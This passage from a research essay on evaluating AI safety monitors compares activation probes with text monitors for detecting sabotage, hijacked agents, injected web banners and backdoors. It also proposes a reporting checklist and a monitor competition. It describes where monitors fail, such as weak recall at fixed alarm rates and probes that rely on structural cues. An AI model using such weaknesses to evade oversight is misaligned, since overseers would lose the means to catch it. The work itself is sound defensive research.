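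| High-stakes conversations | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 74% | 11.8% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Hijacked agents | Text | 0.786 | 5% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Hijacked agents | Text and activations | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Failing web agents | Text | 0.850 | – | – | – |
| Failing web agents | Text and activations | 0.871 | – | – | – |

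Activations clearly helped on the first two problems. For high-stakes conversations, they raised AUROC by only 0.017 but raised recall at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). The gain at the 10% setting was too small to be statistically clear. The text baseline for these conversations used only the words, whereas the text baselines for the other problems also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model, so a better text monitor might have narrowed the gap.

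For refusals, the gains were clear at both settings. About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the training data, but on the remaining 762, activations still added 8 points of recall at the 5% setting.

Detection was much worse for the hijacked agents. One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. These results are not quite comparable, because the AUROC is calculated from single attempts, while each case covers up to ten attempts at the same task. Still, a developer who had seen only the AUROC would have expected a useful alarm.

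The 10% setting failed in a different way. Three other monitors flagged 18.7% to 20% of the cases that contained a safe attempt. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate of 18.7% or more, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks. One of the three monitors was the text baseline, so the problem wasn't specific to activation-based monitors.

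The choice of alarm unit also changed the results a great deal. When Gao recalculated the thresholds for a single attempt per case, the text baseline caught 36% of the unsafe cases at the 5% setting. With ten attempts, it caught 5%. (The single-attempt figure rests on only 14 unsafe cases.)

For the web agents, Gao had 23 independent safe cases, too few to certify even a 10% false-positive rate, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting a false-positive rate of zero would therefore be misleading.

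Gao also tried training a refusal monitor to rank well only where the false-positive rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, and it raised fewer false alarms. Selecting by AUROC would therefore have rejected the monitor that worked better at that setting. This one result doesn't show that the training method works in general, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% setting cut recall from 72% to 57%.

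One author did all of this work, and the agents and the refusing model had only 3 to 7 billion parameters. The hijacking test had 38 unsafe cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. The results are good evidence that AUROC can mislead, but they can't show how often activation monitors fail in practice.

### Comparing simple and elaborate monitors

Gao compared text monitors with activation monitors, but the lesson also applies to comparing linear probes with elaborate ones. A developer should compare monitors at the false-positive rate and alarm unit the company will use, because the monitors' ranking can change with these settings.

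In Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the ranking of monitors changed with the alarm threshold. The axial and covariance probes were about even at a 1% false-positive rate per step, but at 5% the axial probe caught 62% of unsafe steps and the covariance probe caught 72%. The averaged linear probes still beat both. Claude Haiku 5.5, reading only text, caught nothing at 1%, mainly because of its refusals, but at 5% it caught 89%, more than any of the probes.

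The right false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If a developer gets a million requests a day and its staff can review 1,000 alarms a day, it should compare monitors at a rate of about 0.1%, which takes at least 2,995 safe cases. If the probe is the first stage of a cascade that can send 5% of traffic to a text monitor, comparing at 5% makes more sense. An elaborate probe might be worth building for one of these uses but not the other.

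Each monitor needs its own threshold, set on the same safe cases. The developer should then check the false-positive rates on the test data, because they may still differ between monitors. In Gao's high-stakes test at the 10% setting, the text baseline flagged 5.0% of safe conversations and the combined monitor flagged 2.3%, so the combined monitor's 8-point lead in recall probably understates its advantage.

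Sometimes neither monitor has both higher recall and fewer false positives. Suppose an elaborate monitor raises recall from 64% to 70% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe, it catches six more unsafe requests per million but raises about 1,000 more false alarms, or about 167 for each extra detection. A developer can decide whether that is a good trade, but not from AUROC alone.

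Schirmer and colleagues compared a single calibrated threshold with a more complex alarm rule that models how scores are distributed at each step, using the same scores for both. Neither consistently caught more unsafe outputs, but the single threshold raised its alarms earlier. In the tests on maths problems, it raised them after about half of the output.

A monitor can have excellent recall and still be useless if its alarms come too late. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) tested monitors that read an agent's logs and warn that it is going to fail, with thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs. On three of four benchmarks, two of the simpler baselines caught at least 81% of failures on average, but usually just before the run ended. The paper's recurrent network warned much earlier. Its memory doesn't seem to be the main reason it predicted failures well, since a version without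 memory ranked risky steps slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two.

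## What a monitor paper should report

Most of the mistakes described so far are hard to spot in a finished paper because they come from leaving something out, such as a well-tuned baseline or the number of versions tried. A standard reporting list would make these gaps obvious. The list below is for papers that claim an elaborate monitor beats a simpler one. Its effort estimates are rough and assume the team has already saved its activations.

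| Item | Status | Failure it prevents | What counts as meeting it | Cost to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and alarm unit | Essential | Readers mistake a good ranking for a working alarm | A sentence naming the behavior, the model, when the monitor scores it, and whether one alarm covers a step, request or task | A paragraph |
| Baselines | Essential | The monitor beats only weak opponents | Scores on the same cases for a tuned linear probe, word counts, length and structure, the model's own answer scores, and a text monitor | A few days, plus the text monitor's compute |
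| Ablation | Essential | The new part gets credit for a gain it didn't cause | A retrained version without the new part but with the same inputs | About a day |
| Matched data and tuning | Essential | The gain comes from better examples or a longer search | The same labels for every trained monitor, and a list of the settings tried for each | As much tuning for the probe as for the new monitor |
| Variants tried | Essential | A lucky version looks typical | The number of versions, the rule for choosing one, and every test score | Almost nothing, if the authors keep logs |
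| Held-out dataset | Essential | The monitor relies on quirks of one dataset | A test on data from another source, which played no part in training or choices | Days, or weeks if the data need labels |
| Paired interval | Essential | Noise looks like a gain | A 95% interval for the difference, from resampling whole tasks | About an hour |
| Recall at fixed false-positive rates | Essential | A good AUROC hides a useless alarm | Recall at 1% and 5% per alarm unit, with thresholds from separate safe cases | At least 299 independent safe cases to certify 1% |
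| Score file | Essential | Outsiders can't find errors | A public file with each case's label, task and score from every monitor | About an hour |
| Simple combination | Desirable | Two cheap monitors would have done as well | An average or cascade of simple monitors at the same total cost | About a day |
| Latency and compute | Desirable | The monitor costs more than it seems to | Added time per alarm unit on named hardware, and training compute | An afternoon |

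Without the essential items, a reader can't tell whether the monitor's added complexity improved detection. The desirable items help a company decide whether an improvement is worth paying for, so they become essential if the authors recommend deploying the monitor. If a paper has too few safe cases to set a threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, the authors should state this and report recall at the lowest false-positive rate they can establish with those cases.

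### How to meet the harder items

A monitor paper should word its claims to match what its experiments tested. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious banners pasted onto screenshots of the web pages an AI agent was using, and it reached an AUROC of 0.998. They then made banners that looked the same but contained gibberish, and the probe could not reliably tell these from the malicious ones. They conclude that the probe distinguishes clean pages from pages with this kind of attack, but that the result doesn't show it detects malicious content. The test used only 20 pairs of banners, so it doesn't show that the probe ignores content either.

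A structural baseline can also expose a flawed test. When the attack was hidden text instead of a banner, Li and colleagues' probes scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a logistic regression on four numbers scored 1.000. One of those numbers was how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. The regression shows that a monitor could pass the test without using the content of the attack. It isn't a practical alternative to the probe, because a deployed monitor would not have that length difference.

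Simple measures of the model's own uncertainty are another baseline that authors often leave out. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) tested probes on agents' tool calls and found that they did not consistently beat three such measures, including the average log-probability of the tokens in the call. In one adversarial condition with Qwen2.5-14B, all three measures had a higher AUROC than the probe.

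Every monitor should score the same cases, even if one monitor needs a lot of compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran some of their text monitors on only every fourth step and the last step of each BashArena run, so they added a comparison that restricts the probe to those steps.

Variants are hard to count because much of the search happens before anyone starts keeping records. *The M4 Competition* mentions an entrant who ran five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months to choose a method. A reasonable rule is to count every version scored on the test data and list the settings searched on the validation data. Authors with only a handful of unsafe examples may be unable to spare any for validation, the situation Tyagi and Heimersheim simulate. Those authors can fix the settings in advance, perhaps by copying ones that worked on another task, and say that they did.

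Overhead figures should cover everything the monitor runs. Gao found that saving one layer's activations added no measurable delay to single requests and a 0.067% delay to batches of eight. Gao notes that these measurements exclude the probe itself and the 14-billion-parameter model used for the text baseline.

Authors should publish the score file with the paper, because promises to share data later are unreliable. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request. In 1,669 cases (93%), they did not. Score files are also easier to release than datasets, since they don't have to include the text of dangerous prompts. Gao's release lets others recompute the reported results from saved scores, but not retrain the monitors. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which tests whether small numerical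 differences between runs of a model affect its probes, promises results for each row of data and the code that produces every table.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers test a recurrent monitor and a linear probe on 500 runs of a coding agent, half of them sabotage. The monitor detects sabotage with an AUROC of 0.93 and the probe with 0.91. The researchers conclude in their paper that remembering earlier steps helps a monitor detect sabotage.

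The lead of 0.02 looks convincing at first. If the runs are independent and the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval for the lead is about 0.008 to 0.032. But the authors used only 100 tasks and ran the agent five times on each. If the errors on runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The interval becomes 1.7 times as wide and runs from about zero to 0.04. The table shows the results of applying the rest of the standard.

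| Item | What the authors find | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and alarm unit | The monitor scores finished runs by one agent, with one alarm per run | Shrinks to detecting this agent's sabotage afterwards |
| Variants tried | They built 12 recurrent versions and chose the best on the test data; the best on validation data scores 0.924 | Lead falls from 0.020 to 0.014 |
| Matched data and tuning | They had tried one setting for the probe; the best of 12 on validation data scores 0.918 | Lead falls to 0.006 |
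| Paired interval | −0.013 to 0.025, resampling whole tasks | No clear lead |
| Ablation | The recurrent monitor scores 0.923 when retrained on shuffled steps | No evidence that the order of steps matters |
| Baselines | Step count 0.71, word counts 0.76, the agent's own answer scores 0.78, text monitor 0.80 | Both activation monitors still clearly beat the other baselines |
| Held-out dataset | Recurrent monitor 0.80, probe 0.81 | No sign that the lead carries over |
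| Recall at fixed false-positive rates | 40 separate safe tasks can certify a 10% rate but not 5%; at 10%, recall is 70% for the recurrent monitor and 69% for the probe | No claim about strict thresholds |
| Simple combination | An average of three linear probes scores 0.923 | A cheaper monitor does about as well |
| Latency and compute | 2 milliseconds per run for the recurrent monitor, 0.1 for the probe | Cost is no obstacle to either |
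| Score file | 500 rows, with task names | Readers can check the interval themselves |

The result about linear probes is still useful, since they ranked this agent's sabotage much better than a text monitor did. The experiment no longer supports the claim about memory, but it doesn't refute it either, because the interval includes gains of up to 0.025. If the true gain is 0.006, the experiment would need about 1,000 tasks for the interval to just exclude zero.

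### Existing checklists and rules

The M competitions enforce several of these items through their hidden data and shared benchmarks. M4's organizers also replicated almost half of the submitted methods, including the top nine, and made the code public. But a competition compares whole entries, so an ablation is still needed to show how much each part of a method contributes.

REFORMS, a checklist by Kapoor and colleagues, has 32 items that 19 researchers agreed on. Some cover how the final model was chosen, whether the baselines are appropriate, and how uncertain the results are. Three others cover leakage, where a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* had argued that earlier checklists neglected this problem. REFORMS is for studies that use machine learning to answer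 a scientific question, not for papers whose main aim is a better method. Most monitor papers are of the second kind, though Kapoor and colleagues think parts of the checklist could help with those too. It has no items on ablations or alarm units.

Gao's Operational Validity Contract is the closest existing scheme for activation monitors. It comes with three levels of claim:

1. The activations contain usable information about the behavior.
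2. Adding them improves on a text baseline that had access to the same information.
3. The alarm works at a threshold fixed in advance.

Gao's monitors for high-stakes conversations and refusals reached the second level, while the two agent monitors reached only the first. No monitor reached the third level, partly because Gao required 80% recall at both false-positive settings. The scheme compares activations with text, so a paper could satisfy it without testing whether an elaborate monitor beats a linear probe.

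Gupta and colleagues provide a checklist for research on human-like misbehavior such as deception. Researchers who follow it define the behavior in measurable terms, list two to five other explanations for it, and test harmless examples that look similar. The checklist covers labels much more thoroughly than the standard above but has little on comparing monitors, so a paper on a deception monitor should use both.

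### Objections

Gupta and colleagues apply the full standard only to papers that claim one monitor beats another. This responds to the objection that checklists slow down exploratory work, which they consider valuable but want labeled as exploratory. A researcher who notices an odd pattern in a model's activations can publish it as a hypothesis, with a simple baseline and a score file. Most items in the full standard take little time compared with building the monitor, though a held-out dataset and a large set of safe cases can be expensive.

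Checklists also seem to change what authors do. According to Kapoor and colleagues, in 2018 about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, came with the necessary code and data. The next year, the organizers introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Some of that increase might have happened without the checklist.

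The standard requires scores but leaves runnable code optional, because requiring every result to be fully reproducible would be a much bigger burden. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

A second objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify precautions, but authors should still describe it as weak. For example, a company can switch on an unproven monitor immediately if false alarms cause little trouble, but the paper about that monitor shouldn't call it proven.

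Fixed baselines become outdated. A probe today would easily outperform a 2024 language model prompted to look for misuse. The standard therefore describes baselines by their role, such as the best linear probe the authors can build or a capable current text monitor. Authors should also include one baseline that never changes, such as a logistic regression on mean activations, to help readers compare papers from different years.

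### A shared competition for monitors

Authors choose their own test data, a problem that a competition could fix but a checklist can't. The closest precedent is TrojAI, a program on detecting backdoored models, which IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, funded from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. In each round, teams received some labelled models to train on and submitted a detector. NIST, the US standards agency, ran each detector offline on hidden models. Teams could debug on a small practice server, and NIST limited how often they could submit. NIST also reran the detectors on the public training models to measure overfitting. TrojAI generated 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

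Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, applied a linear classifier to models' weights instead of their activations. It had the highest or joint-highest AUROC in three of six TrojAI rounds, even though competing teams generally tailored their methods to each round. But in a round where the hidden models had different triggers from the training models, it scored 0.52, while the best competing method scored 0.93. Without that round, the classifier would have looked much more dependable than it was.

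A monitor competition would need new language models each round, so that entrants couldn't tune their monitors to one familiar model. Since a probe has to be retrained for each model, teams would submit a program that trains a monitor, and the organizers would run it on the new model's activations. TrojAI similarly required official entries to be able to retrain on a new set of models. Storing the activations would be manageable. At two bytes per number, activations from six layers of Kimi K3 take up about 86 kilobytes per token, so 5,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would need 4.3 terabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for TrojAI's models.

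The hidden data should come in two parts. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends setting aside a random share of the cases when building a benchmark, so that the hidden cases differ from the public ones only by chance. A second hidden set, from a different source, would test how well monitors handle unfamiliar data. To estimate a recall of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, the organizers would need roughly

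0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 320

independent unsafe cases in each set. They would also need thousands of safe ones to test very low false-positive rates.

Labels would be harder to get right. TrojAI's detectors often flagged models that were just badly trained, because a model that keeps making the same mistake can look as if it has a backdoor. Deception is even more ambiguous, so the first rounds should stick to behavior the organizers can plant or check, such as sabotage with an assigned side task.

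The organizers could borrow rules from *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), which proposes a sealed exam for language models. Teams freeze their entries before anyone outside the organizing committee sees the problems, one central program runs every entry, and the organizers release everything afterwards. They also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed files in advance, so others can check that nobody changed them. Cruz and Aji cite the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model and revealed only the best. Limiting each team to one frozen entry would prevent this. Cruz and Aji would keep even the types of task secret, but monitors need to be trained for a particular behavior, so the organizers should announce the behaviors and hide the datasets.

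The organizers should enter the simple baselines themselves, including a tuned linear probe, a text monitor and an average of the two. Separate compute limits would keep low-compute probes from competing directly with large text monitors. For misuse monitors, a final stage could give attackers a fixed number of attempts to evade each frozen entry.

Attracting entrants may be difficult. TrojAI drew less involvement from outside researchers than Reese and colleagues had hoped. They don't explain why, but teams had to package their programs, upload them and wait for the results of each debugging attempt, which may have put some off. M5 drew thousands of teams, who only had to submit forecasts. A monitor competition could have a similarly simple beginners' track, in which teams download unlabelled activations and send back a file of scores. TrojAI's organizers rejected take-home tests of this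 kind because people might solve cases by hand. With thousands of cases and a deadline of a day or two, that seems a small risk for a track that doesn't decide the official ranking.
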